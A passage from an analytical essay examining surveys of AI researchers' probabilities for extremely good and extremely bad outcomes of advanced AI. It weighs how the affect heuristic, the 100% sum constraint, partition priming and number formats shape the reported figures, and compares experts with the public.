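In the first row, researchers who give some probability to one extreme are a little less likely than the rest to give any to the other. In the last row, they are much more likely to. The difference comes from how many researchers give no probability to either extreme. If many do, researchers differ mainly in whether they take extreme outcomes seriously at all.

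We can score each respondent 1 or 0 for each extreme, depending on whether they gave it any probability. With an overlap of 64%, the correlation between the two scores can be no lower than −0.22, the value for the first row. It can be as high as +1, if the same 64% gave some probability to both extremes and everyone else gave none to either. The 64% therefore rules out a strong inverse link between allowing for one extreme and allowing for the other, but not a weak one of the size the psychology would lead us to expect.

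All this concerns only who gave zero and who did not, and leaves out how much probability anyone gave.

### Net optimists compared with everyone else

One comparison does use the amounts of probability respondents gave. Grace and colleagues report how many net optimists gave at least 5% to the extremely bad outcome, but not how many of the other respondents did. The second figure can be calculated from the first and the more precise percentages in their preprint.

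Among all respondents, 57.8% gave at least 5% to "extremely bad". Net optimists were 68.3% of respondents, and 48.4% of them did so. That leaves 31.7% of respondents who were not net optimists, and the share of these who gave at least 5% is

(57.8 − 0.683 × 48.4) / 0.317 ≈ 78%.

Among respondents who were not net optimists, 78% gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 48% of net optimists. The first group consists of net pessimists and anyone who gave good and bad outcomes equal probability, such as a person who put 20% on each outcome.

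Part of the gap of 30 percentage points comes from how net optimists are defined, because a respondent's answer for "extremely bad" helps decide whether she counts as one. A higher answer makes her less likely to count, whatever she feels about AI. So although people who were more hopeful overall saw less danger, the gap is weaker evidence for the inverse link than it seems.

We can get an idea of how large the built-in part might be by imagining respondents who have no views and divide the 100% at random, with every possible division equally likely. Half of them would be net optimists. Of these, 73% would give at least 5% to the extremely bad outcome, compared with 90% of the others, a gap of 17 percentage points without any feelings or beliefs behind it.

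The two gaps start from different levels, so comparing odds is fairer. In the survey, the odds of giving at least 5% to "extremely bad" were about 3.8 times as high for people who were not net optimists as for net optimists. For the random respondents, they would be about 3.3 times as high. Unlike the random respondents, real people prefer round numbers and give "extremely bad" much less than a fifth of the total. Even so, the comparison suggests that arithmetic could explain most of the gap.

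A fairer test would classify people only by their answers about the good outcomes, then compare the probabilities they gave to the extremely bad one. This would remove the most obvious circularity, but not all of it, because each person's five answers still have to add up to 100%.

### What adding up to 100% does to a correlation

In the psychologists' experiments, participants rated risk and benefit on separate scales, so they could rate a technology high on both or low on both. Respondents to the five-outcome question must divide 100% among the outcomes, so someone who puts 70% on "extremely good" can put at most 30% on "extremely bad".

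Because the probabilities must add up to 100%, the correlation between the two answers is pushed below zero. If there were only two outcomes, every point added to one would come from the other, and the correlation would be exactly −1. With five outcomes, a point added to one is spread across the other four as a reduction, so the effect on any one of them is weaker.

The size of the effect is easy to work out if the five outcomes are interchangeable, meaning that the answers for each vary by the same amount and every pair is related in the same way. Let *V* be the variance of each answer across respondents and *C* the covariance of any two. The variance of a total is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair, of which there are 20. Since the total is 100% for everybody, it has no variance:

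5*V* + 20*C* = 0, so *C* = −*V*/4.

Dividing by *V* gives a correlation of −1/4, which is what we should expect between "extremely good" and "extremely bad" even if respondents' feelings had no influence.

The earlier studies suggested that the affect heuristic might produce a correlation between −0.1 and −0.37 when different people judge the same technology. A correlation of −0.25 in the researchers' answers would fall near the middle of that range, but it would not show that they judge by feeling, because the requirement that each person's answers total 100% could produce the same correlation.

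The five outcomes are not really interchangeable, because respondents gave much more to some than to others. Statisticians often describe random shares of unequal size with the Dirichlet distribution, in which shares are related only through having to add up. Under this model, with the 2023 averages of 23% and 9%, the correlation between the two extremes would be

−√[(0.23 × 0.09) / (0.77 × 0.91)] ≈ −0.17.

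The right benchmark is therefore probably closer to zero than −0.25, but how close depends on how well the model fits the answers.

Because each respondent's probabilities add up to 100%, the covariances of "extremely bad" with the other four outcomes across respondents must add up to minus its own variance, so at least one of those correlations must be negative. The correlation between "extremely bad" and "extremely good" could still be positive if people who give more probability to both extremes give less to the outcomes in the middle.

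### Extremity and balance

Two further quantities help show when the probabilities of both extremes rise together. A respondent's extremity is the probability she gives to an extremely good outcome from HLMI plus the probability she gives to an extremely bad one. Her balance is the probability of the good extreme minus that of the bad, so it is positive when she thinks the good extreme is more likely.

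The variance of a sum of two quantities contains twice their covariance, and the variance of their difference contains minus twice their covariance. Subtracting the second variance from the first leaves four times the covariance:

Cov(good, bad) = [Var(extremity) − Var(balance)] / 4.

So the two probabilities rise together if researchers differ more in extremity than in balance. If they differ more in balance, one probability tends to fall as the other rises. Here are four invented respondents, each of whom puts the rest of the 100% on the middle outcomes:

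| Respondent | Extremely good | Extremely bad | Extremity | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| C | 30 | 20 | 50 | 10 |
| D | 40 | 10 | 50 | 30 |

The variance of extremity is 354.69 and the variance of balance is 129.69. The covariance between the two probabilities is a quarter of the difference (225), or +56.25. None of the four thinks the worst outcome is more likely than the best. They differ mostly in that A and B expect HLMI to have fairly ordinary effects, while C and D give an even chance to something extreme.

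Now suppose a second group gives the same eight probabilities but pairs them differently, so that A answers 5 and 20, B answers 10 and 10, C answers 30 and 5, and D answers 40 and 5. The variance of extremity falls to 92.19, the variance of balance rises to 392.19, and the covariance becomes −75. The correlation is about +0.6 in the first group and about −0.9 in the second.

Both groups have the same mean and median for each extreme, and the same share of people above any threshold for either extreme taken alone. All eight people give both extremes a nonzero probability. The 64%, the mean of 9% and the median of 5% could therefore come from a survey in which people who give one extreme a higher probability also tend to give the other a higher one, or from a survey in which they tend to give the other a lower one.

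The identity also shows how feelings would affect the covariance. In the simple model of the affect heuristic, a person who likes a technology raises her estimate of its benefit and lowers her estimate of its risk by the same amount. For the two extremes, this changes her balance but not her extremity. If researchers differ in how they feel about AI, their balances vary more, which makes the covariance more negative.

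A positive covariance would therefore not prove that feelings play no part. Researchers might disagree so much about how powerful HLMI will be that the resulting differences in how extreme an outcome they expect outweigh a real effect of feelings. The pull toward equal shares could also outweigh that effect, if some people spread their probability widely over the listed outcomes and others put nearly all of it in the middle.

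### What the published answers leave open

The published figures count against the most extreme version of the inverse link, in which hopeful researchers rule out catastrophe and fearful ones rule out flourishing. At most 36% of respondents could have answered that way, and some of them may have given zero to both extremes. Nearly half of the net optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and more than half of the net pessimists gave at least 5% to extremely good ones.

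The correlations in the psychology research, −0.1 or even −0.37, are weak enough that many people could still see both great benefit and great danger. A survey could easily find such a correlation even if 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremes. Grace and colleagues write that many people who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones. That doesn't show whether such people are more common than they would be if the two probabilities were unrelated.

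Grace and colleagues have posted the anonymised answers, which could settle this, on the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers share their materials. Anyone could use the 2,704 rows to count how many respondents gave zero probability to each extreme and to both, and replace the invented 80% with real numbers. Comparing the variance of extremity with the variance of balance would then show whether the two probabilities rise together. A rank correlation would be a useful check because it uses the order of the answers rather than their size, whereas a few people who put 90% or 100% on one extreme can dominate a covariance.

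To separate the inverse link from the effect of the 100% total, we need to divide each respondent's probability of "extremely bad" by the probability she did not give to "extremely good". The result is her probability of the worst outcome if the best one does not happen. For example, someone who answers 40% for "extremely good" and 10% for "extremely bad" has 60% left after the first answer, and gives a sixth of that to the worst outcome.

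If the two answers are related only because they must add up to 100%, as in the Dirichlet model, this fraction should be about the same however much people gave to "extremely good". If there were an inverse link, the fraction would fall as "extremely good" rose, because hopeful researchers would give the worst outcome a smaller part of what they had left. The fraction tends to rise in the first group of invented respondents, from about 5% for A to 17% for D, and to fall in the second, from 21% to 8%.

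## What AI experts say when they rate benefits and risks directly

Separate ratings of benefit and risk, for example from 1 to 6, test the inverse link between them more directly than the five-outcome question does. Probabilities in that question must add up to 100%, so raising some means lowering others. Separate ratings don't have this constraint, so it cannot explain a negative correlation between them.

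Ratings are worse than probabilities in other ways. One person may give a 5 where another with the same view gives a 4, and neither number can be converted into a probability of disaster. Some people also choose high numbers on almost every scale, which raises the correlation between benefit and risk ratings and can hide part of an inverse relationship.

### AI experts and the German public

The most direct evidence comes from RWTH Aachen University in Germany, where communication researchers asked people about 71 things that AI might do or cause within ten years, from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity". *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 1,100 people who broadly represent the German population. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues,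 2024) compares those answers with the answers of 119 academic AI experts, whom the team found through its own contacts and the published addresses of authors and conference speakers.

Each participant rated a random 15 of the 71 statements. They used six-point scales to judge how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how harmful for society, how useful, and how positive or negative overall. The team rescaled the answers from −100 to +100 and left out harm to society because those ratings were almost identical to those for personal risk.

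On average, the experts rated risk at 19 and benefit at 15, while the public rated risk at 35 and benefit at −5. The experts therefore saw more benefit and less risk than the public did. The correlations show whether people within each group who saw more benefit also saw less risk.

| Who gave the ratings | What the correlation compares | Correlation between risk and benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 members of the public | The 71 statements, using average ratings | −0.52 |
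| 1,100 members of the public | People, using each person's averages | −0.64 |
| 119 AI experts | People, using each person's averages | −0.30 |

A caption in the expert paper describes the last two figures as correlations across topics. But the sample sizes beside them are numbers of people, and in their paper on the public, Brauner and colleagues describe the same −0.64 as the correlation across individuals.

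Experts who saw more risk in AI tended to see less benefit, but the tendency was much weaker than among the public. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between risk and benefit ratings runs from −0.45 to −0.12 for the experts and from −0.67 to −0.60 for the public, and the difference between the two correlations is more than four times its standard error. If the ratings were normally distributed, about 20% of the experts would be above their group's median for both risk and benefit, compared with 14% of the public. If the two ratings were unrelated, the figure would be 25%.

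The public's −0.64 looks far stronger than the −0.12 among Australian students with no time limit. But the students' figure compares single ratings of one item, and this one compares averages of 15 ratings, which cancel out much of the noise in single answers. Suppose that a fifth of the variation in single ratings comes from lasting differences in how risky or how useful people think AI is, and that these lasting views correlate at −0.8. If the rest is unrelated noise, the correlation between single ratings of risk and benefit would be only

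−0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16,

while the correlation between averages of 15 ratings would be

−0.16 / (0.2 + 0.8/15) ≈ −0.63.

On the same assumptions, the experts' correlation of −0.30 would shrink to about −0.07 for single ratings, close to the average of −0.10 among the Swedish nanotechnology specialists. These figures are only a guide, because the "fifth" is invented. But they show why a correlation from this study should not be compared with one from the earlier studies, and why a single answer to the five-outcome question might show only a weak link even if people's underlying views were strongly linked.

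### What the ratings measure

The Aachen team's last scale, from negative to positive, comes close to measuring how people felt about AI. The original affect experiments did not measure feelings about the technologies they studied. If one overall feeling produced both the risk and benefit ratings, and the last scale captured it, the correlation between risk and benefit should equal the product of their correlations with that scale. For the public, this product is −0.749 × 0.869, or −0.65, and the actual correlation is −0.64. For the experts, it is −0.418 × 0.712, or −0.30, the same as the actual correlation.

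The close fit in both groups is what the affect heuristic predicts. The groups differ in that the experts' overall verdict on AI was closely tied to how useful they thought it was but only loosely to how risky. However, participants gave this verdict last and may have derived it from the risk and benefit ratings they had just entered. Brauner and colleagues suggest that people may make the two ratings consistent to avoid holding conflicting views.

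Speed may also matter. The median participant finished in under ten minutes, which allows less than eight seconds for each of the 75 ratings even if they did nothing else. The hurried students in Australia had 5.2 seconds. The Aachen researchers accept that their method captures quick, emotional reactions more than careful judgment.

The experts considered some developments both risky and useful. They rated the statement that AI "can recreate itself" at 60 for risk and 19 for benefit, and the statement that it "destroys many jobs" at 46 for risk and 13 for benefit. The public gave both statements similar risk ratings but negative benefit ratings. These are averages, so both ratings could be high even if some experts saw mostly risk and others mostly benefit.

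Experts gave "destroys humanity" a risk rating of only 31, compared with 58 for "divides society" and 74 for "knows everything about me". Many of them probably counted likelihood as part of risk, since they rated the destruction of humanity as very unlikely within ten years (−76) and can hardly have thought it would be less harmful than a divided society. Others may have rated only how bad it would be if it happened.

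Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI*, object to general risk scales because a high rating for AI in the courts could reflect a fear of wrongful convictions, biased judgments or judges without empathy, and we can't tell which from the number alone. For the same reason, an expert's average risk rating is a poor guide to how likely she thinks an extremely bad outcome is.

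### What worries AI researchers most

One remedy is to let researchers name their own worries, as O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) did in a University College London (UCL) survey reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online since 2020, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 responses. About three quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

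One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three categories to each answer. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, meaning a catastrophe as severe as human extinction, came up in 3.4% of answers, less often than hype.

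O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most AI researchers see AI as a "normal" technology whose dangers lie mainly in how people use it. They want policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. They also criticise the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues for treating researchers as forecasters, because they think asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain researchers' views are. Karanam, who did most of the sorting for *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers with a qualified no and points out that a larger group worried about controlling future AI systems.

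The 3.4% and the 2023 finding that 58% of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance can both be right. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may worry more about fake news, which she already sees every day. Respondents to the five-outcome question also had to assume that HLMI will exist, whereas the UCL team let its respondents consider any AI, including the chatbots of 2024. The categories are also based mostly on the cause of the harm rather than its size, so a researcher who wrote about "bad actors" may have meant a deadly engineered virus or an email scam. Karanam notes that few of those who mentioned misuse described a specific case.

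If people compared harms by multiplying size by probability, a 5% chance of extinction would outweigh almost any amount of fake news. If most researchers firmly believed in such a chance and worried in proportion, we would expect far more of them to mention it than did. So either many do not firmly believe in it, or their worries depend on something other than expected harm, such as how soon the harm will come or how easily they can picture it.

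One pattern in the answers does not fit the inverse link. About half of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, is inevitable. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* reports that these researchers were more likely than the others to see more benefits than risks. Yet they were also more likely to name existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry, though few in either group did (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not think AGI inevitable).

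### Why "roughly equal" is ambiguous

The UCL team also asked how AI's benefits compare with its risks. According to Tech Brew, 54% of the researchers saw more benefits, 33% thought the two roughly equal, and 9% saw more risks. In a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics, 28% of the British public saw more risks.

Suppose one researcher expects AI to cure most diseases but thinks it could also kill everyone, while a colleague expects it to do little more than improve office software. If they rated benefit and risk separately, the first might give 6 for each and the second 1 for each. Both would answer "roughly equal" if asked only how benefits compare with risks. The 33% who gave that answer could all be like the first researcher, all like the second, or any mixture. The 54% is nearly as unclear, because it includes both people who rate benefit 6 and risk 5 and people who rate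 them 6 and 1.

Psychologists call the first researcher's attitude ambivalent, meaning that she has strong positive and strong negative views of the same thing. A common formula for attitudinal ambivalence takes the average of a positive rating *P* and a negative rating *N*, then subtracts the gap between them:

(*P* + *N*)/2 − |*P* − *N*|.

| Benefit (*P*) | Risk (*N*) | Average | Gap | Ambivalence |
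|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The formula gives different scores, 6 and 1, to the two researchers who would both have answered "roughly equal". The average of the ratings corresponds to extremity for probabilities, and the gap corresponds to balance without its plus or minus sign. But combining them into one score loses information again. The last two people in the table both score 3, although one expects great benefit with considerable risk and the other is lukewarm about both. It is safer to keep the two ratings and use the score only as a summary.

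The UCL researchers ticked possible benefits and harms on separate lists rather than rating benefit and risk on separate scales. 75% chose better access to education as a benefit, and 77% chose misinformation as a harm. If the same people completed both lists, at least 52% chose both, so most of them see some good and some harm in AI. The ticks do not show how much of either they expect.

Opinions about policy are just as hard to interpret. Some of the researchers who favoured slowing or stopping advanced AI in the survey that Sandle reported may expect little good from it, while others may expect so much good that they want to avoid ruining it. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, shows that the second view exists. It calls for tools that would allow a deliberate slowdown and warns of a "real risk" that AI will outrun human control,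 but it also holds out the prospect of "a dramatically better future". The signatories chose to sign, so we can't infer from their number how common this combination of views is among researchers.

### How many people see both high risk and high benefit

In *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (2025), Bao, Calice and Brossard do estimate how common this combination is. They surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and compared them with members of the public, using latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results:

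| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risk and high benefit) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Ambivalence was the most common attitude among the scientists, and was nearly twice as common among them as among the public. This makes the answers to the five-outcome question seem less strange, because many AI researchers see both great promise and great danger in AI even when they aren't asked to divide 100% among possible outcomes.

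Judging by the group sizes, risk and benefit are about equally opposed in the minds of scientists and the public. To estimate this, we can score high ratings as +1 and low ratings as −1. We treat the positive group as high on benefit and low on risk, the sceptical group as the reverse, the indifferent group as low on both, and the ambiguous group as 0 on both. The correlation between risk and benefit is then −0.08 for the scientists and −0.09 for the public.

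The two correlations are almost the same because scientists mostly rate the benefits highly, whether or not they see much risk. As a result, more of them rate both highly, but a correlation depends on whether those who see more benefit than their colleagues also see less risk. The calculation is crude because it ignores differences within each group and relies on guesses about what some of the labels mean. Correlations calculated from the individual ratings could well be stronger or further apart.

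### Whether experts really differ from the public

AI experts probably show a weaker inverse link between perceived benefits and risks than the public, but nearly all of the evidence comes from one small study. The 119 experts in the Aachen comparison were not a random sample of AI researchers. Most worked in Germany, and they included both junior and prominent researchers. Half had published five papers or fewer, and 62 described their knowledge of AI as "basic" or "well-informed" rather than expert. Grace and colleagues' respondents had all published at leading venues, and the link could be weaker or stronger among them.

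Members of the public also answered several sets of questions about their personality and attitude to technology that the experts did not, yet both groups took about the same time overall, so the experts probably had longer to think about each rating. Among the Australian students, time pressure made people who rated benefits higher much more likely to rate risks lower, so some of the gap between the experts and the public may be due to haste rather than expertise.

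Even if the gap is real, experts could still rely on their feelings as much as the public does. In the simple model of the affect heuristic, the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit depends both on how much weight people give their feelings and on how much those feelings differ from person to person. People who work on AI may mostly like it, while the public includes enthusiasts, people who detest it and people who have hardly thought about it. If experts' feelings are more alike, that alone would weaken the link between their judgments of risk and benefit.

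## How much the form of the question shapes the answers

The five-outcome question requires researchers to enter five numbers that add up to 100%, on a subject that many of them have barely considered. People in that position tend to take hints from the question, so the list of options, the examples beside them and the use of percentages could make researchers seem to expect both extremes more than they do. The researchers who chose to reply may also differ from those who didn't.

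### The pull toward equal shares

Someone who knows nothing about next week's weather might give Sunday a one-in-seven chance of being the hottest day, because it is one of seven. If the question instead makes her think of two possibilities, that Sunday will be hotter than every other day or that it won't, she may say something closer to one in two. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, called an equal split among the possibilities an "ignorance prior" and found that people's probabilities lean toward it even when they have some relevant knowledge.

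In one experiment, 73 students read that a company planned to offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants. They also read part of a reference letter that described one applicant, K.T., as cheerful, bright and hardworking, but somewhat set in her ways. All of them then estimated her chance of an offer, but the question was worded in two ways. For 32 students, the wording suggested two possibilities, an offer or no offer, which would each have a 50% chance if they were equally likely. For the other 41, it suggested comparing K.T. with all the applicants, who would each have a 10% chance if they were equally likely to get an offer. The median estimate was 40% in the first group and 23% in the second.

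In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated this experiment and three others with 603 Americans. The medians for K.T. were 70% and 50%. Wording also changed the answers to two questions about the weather, but it made no reliable difference when people judged which share price would rise most, or when they chose between a bet and a guaranteed $10. Most of the effects were smaller than in 2003.

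Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every listed option the same probability, then adjust too little toward what they believe. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis, who work with probabilities for a living, still showed it. AI researchers are probably susceptible to it too, since few of them can know much about what HLMI would do to humanity over centuries.

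Researchers' forecasts depend on wording. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to outdo people at every task, and asked others the same about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, even though an occupation consists almost entirely of tasks. Wording was not the only difference, since the occupation question came after several questions about particular jobs.

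The simplest model of the pull, which *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* develops, treats a person's answer as a weighted mixture. If *p* is the probability she believes, *n* the number of options and *w* the strength of the pull, then

answer = (1 − *w*)*p* + *w*/*n*.

With five outcomes, the equal share is 20%. Suppose a respondent believes that an extremely bad outcome has no chance at all, but the list pulls her a quarter of the way to equal shares. She will answer

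(0.75 × 0%) + (0.25 × 20%) = 5%,

which is the survey's median. The pull would raise her answer for the other extreme too. If she really believes in a 60% chance of "on balance good", a 40% chance of "more or less neutral" and nothing else, she will enter 5, 50, 35, 5 and 5. She would then count toward the 64% who gave some probability to both extremes, while believing that neither can happen.

The same formula gives the belief behind any answer, for a pull of a given strength:

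| Strength of the pull | Belief behind an answer of 5% | Behind 10% | Behind 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 10% | 40% |
| A tenth | 3.3% | 8.9% | 42.2% |
| A fifth | 1.3% | 7.5% | 45% |
| A quarter | 0% | 6.7% | 46.7% |

A strength of 0.25 is plausible for the pull toward equal shares. In Ding and Feldman's job question, the equal shares for the two wordings were 40 points apart and the average answers were 12.4 points apart, which implies a pull of 12.4/40, or about 0.3. The same calculation gives values from 0.04 to 0.47 for their other four probability questions, and the average for all five is about 0.2. The true pull may be stronger, because some participants probably ignored the possibilities the wording suggested and pictured their own.

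But the pull cannot have been this strong for everyone. A pull of a quarter would raise every answer to at least 5%, yet 42% of the researchers gave "extremely bad" less than that, and 36% gave zero to at least one extreme. The pull also doesn't do much to explain why 38% gave "extremely bad" 10% or more, since even with a pull of a quarter, an answer of 10% reflects a belief of nearly 7%. It is most likely to matter for the many researchers who answered about 5%.

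The most direct test would be to change the list of options. If one version of the question split "extremely bad" into "human extinction" and "other extremely bad outcomes", making six options, the respondent who believes in neither would give the two a combined 8.3% instead of 5%. The surveys have always offered the same five options, so they can't show whether real researchers would do this.

### Asking about extinction on its own

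The separate extinction questions are the next best check, because they list no categories and require a single number. If the five-option list alone had created the 5%, the median answer to these questions should have been close to zero. Each respondent in 2023 got one of three versions, at random, of a question about how likely something was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

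| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

All three medians are well above zero, and in each version a larger share of respondents gave at least 10% than the 38% who did so for "extremely bad". For these questions, respondents also weren't told to assume that HLMI will exist. The results therefore rule out the possibility that the typical researcher thinks catastrophe is impossible and says 5% only because the question lists five outcomes.

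Even a question about a single event could pull answers toward an equal split. It suggests two possibilities, that the event happens or that it doesn't, so an equal split gives each 50%. Someone who believed the probability was zero would answer 5% if pulled just a tenth of the way toward 50%.

If the same pull acts on both kinds of question, answers about extinction should be higher than answers for "extremely bad", because 50% is further up the scale than 20%. For the first version the medians are equal, which suggests no pull at all. The median of 10% for the version about losing control would fit a pull of one sixth and an underlying belief of only 2%:

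(5/6 × 2%) + (1/6 × 20%) = 5%, and (5/6 × 2%) + (1/6 × 50%) = 10%.

The question's form accounts for either none of the typical answer or more than half of it, depending on which version we use. The medians jump between round numbers, so they are too coarse to show how large the effect is.

The order of the questions further weakens the check. The extinction question came at the end, after nearly everyone had divided the 100%. A researcher who had typed 5% beside "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a few minutes earlier might well repeat it to be consistent. In AI Impacts' FAQ of October 2025, Grace argues that the finding is robust because four different questions gave similar medians. This agreement would be more convincing if each researcher had answered only one of the questions.

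The second version should also have received lower answers than the first, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. But its median was higher in both 2022 and 2023. The difference between 47% and 51% in 2023 is small enough to be chance, but researchers with a settled estimate should have given a clearly lower figure for part of the risk than for the whole. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The hundred-year limit did lower the answers, as it should have.

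Questions that don't ask for a probability can leave a very different impression. Grace and colleagues mention a 2022 survey of computational linguists in which 36% agreed, and 64% disagreed, that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. A person could give such an event a 5% chance and still not call it plausible, so this result needn't conflict with Grace and colleagues' own survey. Newspapers could still report the two surveys as contradicting each other on whether most researchers see a danger of catastrophe.

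### What counts as extreme

The example given for the extremely good outcome, "rapid growth in human flourishing", is much milder than the one for the extremely bad outcome, "human extinction". Many people would say the past two centuries of rising incomes and longer lives already qualify as rapid growth in human flourishing. A good outcome as extreme as extinction would be something like a permanent end to disease, poverty and war.

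The good extreme is easier to reach, so it should get more probability even from researchers whose hopes and fears are equally strong. The averages of 23% for "extremely good" and 9% for "extremely bad" are therefore a poor measure of how far hope outweighs fear. The mismatch also makes it less surprising that the same researcher gives probability to both extremes. Judged by the question's own examples, a researcher does so by expecting AI to do roughly what electricity and antibiotics did, with a small chance that it kills everyone.

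It's also unclear which disasters respondents had in mind. Grace and colleagues note that the answers for "extremely bad" outcomes were close to those about extinction, and suggest that most of the disasters respondents imagined involved extinction or permanent disempowerment. But disempowerment could mean anything from enslavement to a comfortable life in a world run by machines.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace lists asking about extinction and disempowerment together as one of the survey's main weaknesses. Some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction, and in her experience AI researchers often express more concern about other issues, so literal extinction may make up only a small part of the 5%. She adds that the two words may suggest different causes. Extinction might suggest a weapon or an engineered plague, while disempowerment might suggest a gradual handover of decisions.

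Another part of the survey gives some idea of the alternatives. Before the five-outcome question, about half of the respondents rated how much concern eleven possible developments deserve. Of these respondents, 73% said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserve "substantial" or "extreme" concern, and 73% said the same about dangerous groups using AI to make tools such as engineered viruses. A permanent worldwide dictatorship could well count as "extremely bad", though humanity would survive it.

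A random half of respondents saw this list, so comparing the two halves would show whether reading about eleven dangers makes people more pessimistic. If it does, those who saw the list should have given more probability to "extremely bad" than those who didn't. Anyone could check this in the data Grace and colleagues have posted.

### Very small probabilities

A respondent who thinks extinction has a one-in-a-million chance has no natural way to say so on a scale from 0 to 100. In a public survey that Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023, college graduates gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first read the odds of various events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the X in "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about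 600,000 times lower.

The follow-up changed the number format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which had more effect. Its wording can also bias answers. Someone who has just read that a random newborn has a 1-in-10-million chance of becoming US president may choose a number of that size, just as someone given a percentage scale may choose 5%.

Grace replied to this finding in the FAQ. She first argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, and that "it's hard to see how you would get to 5%". This is a good argument against simple rounding. But an even larger gap did appear among the graduates, whose median for human extinction from any cause was 5% when they answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the other format.

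Her second argument is that many researchers gave other answers, such as 10% or 50%, and she doubts that these are all confused ways of expressing a minuscule number. She also thinks it would be odd if many people really believed the risk was above 10% and hardly any believed it was about 5%. This argument is somewhat convincing, particularly for the answers of 10% and 20%, but less so for 50%, which a person with no idea might also give for an event that either happens or doesn't.

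She also argues that if careful thought showed the risk to be tiny, the people who had thought most about it should give the lowest estimates. But respondents who said they had thought a lot about how smarter-than-human machines might affect society gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than other respondents' estimates. They may have thought about the subject because they were already worried, though, so their answers don't show how more thought would change other people's estimates.

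Her last point is the strongest. As far as she knew, the effect had appeared only once, and even if it turns out to be common, the very low numbers may be no more reliable than the percentages. Karger was similarly cautious about his own figures in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, saying that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains" and that the numbers might be too high or too low.

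People who worked on the study expected the format to affect experts less. In a discussion of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one of the institute's staff wrote that this was because most of its experts already had considered views. In November 2025, Bouchard (2025) revived the debate in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, citing the drop as proof that wording can bias a survey enormously. Connacher Murphy, an author of the panel's report, answered that the drop shows a difficulty in measuring low probabilities, which he distinguished from the effects of phrasing in general. He said the institute was testing how much such effects influence its panel.

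A percentage scale doesn't force people to say 5%. Karger and colleagues also questioned superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. They too answered in percentages, and their median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% for AI experts. The experts' higher figure didn't come from haste either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups spent four months trying to persuade each other, with rewards for good arguments, and neither changed the other's views much.

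Until someone asks AI researchers to answer in the form "1 in X", we can't rule out that many of their 5% answers would shrink, perhaps by a lot. A drop by a factor of a million seems unlikely, because they are used to working with probabilities. But there's little reason to read 5% as meaning much more than "unlikely, but worth taking seriously".

The number format affects the 64% figure, which counts everyone who gave both extremes a probability above zero. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 0.01% chance counts toward the 64% if she types 1 but not if she types 0. If the five-outcome question had asked for answers as 1-in-X, every respondent would have given both extremes some probability, even if the probabilities were a thousand times smaller, because zero can't be written that way. Grace accepts that many of the answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions. She is right that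 this cannot affect the median and hardly affects the mean, but it does affect how many researchers seem to give both extremes some probability. The share of net optimists who gave "extremely bad" at least 5% avoids this problem, but it depends more on whether people who answer 5% mean it.

### Who answered

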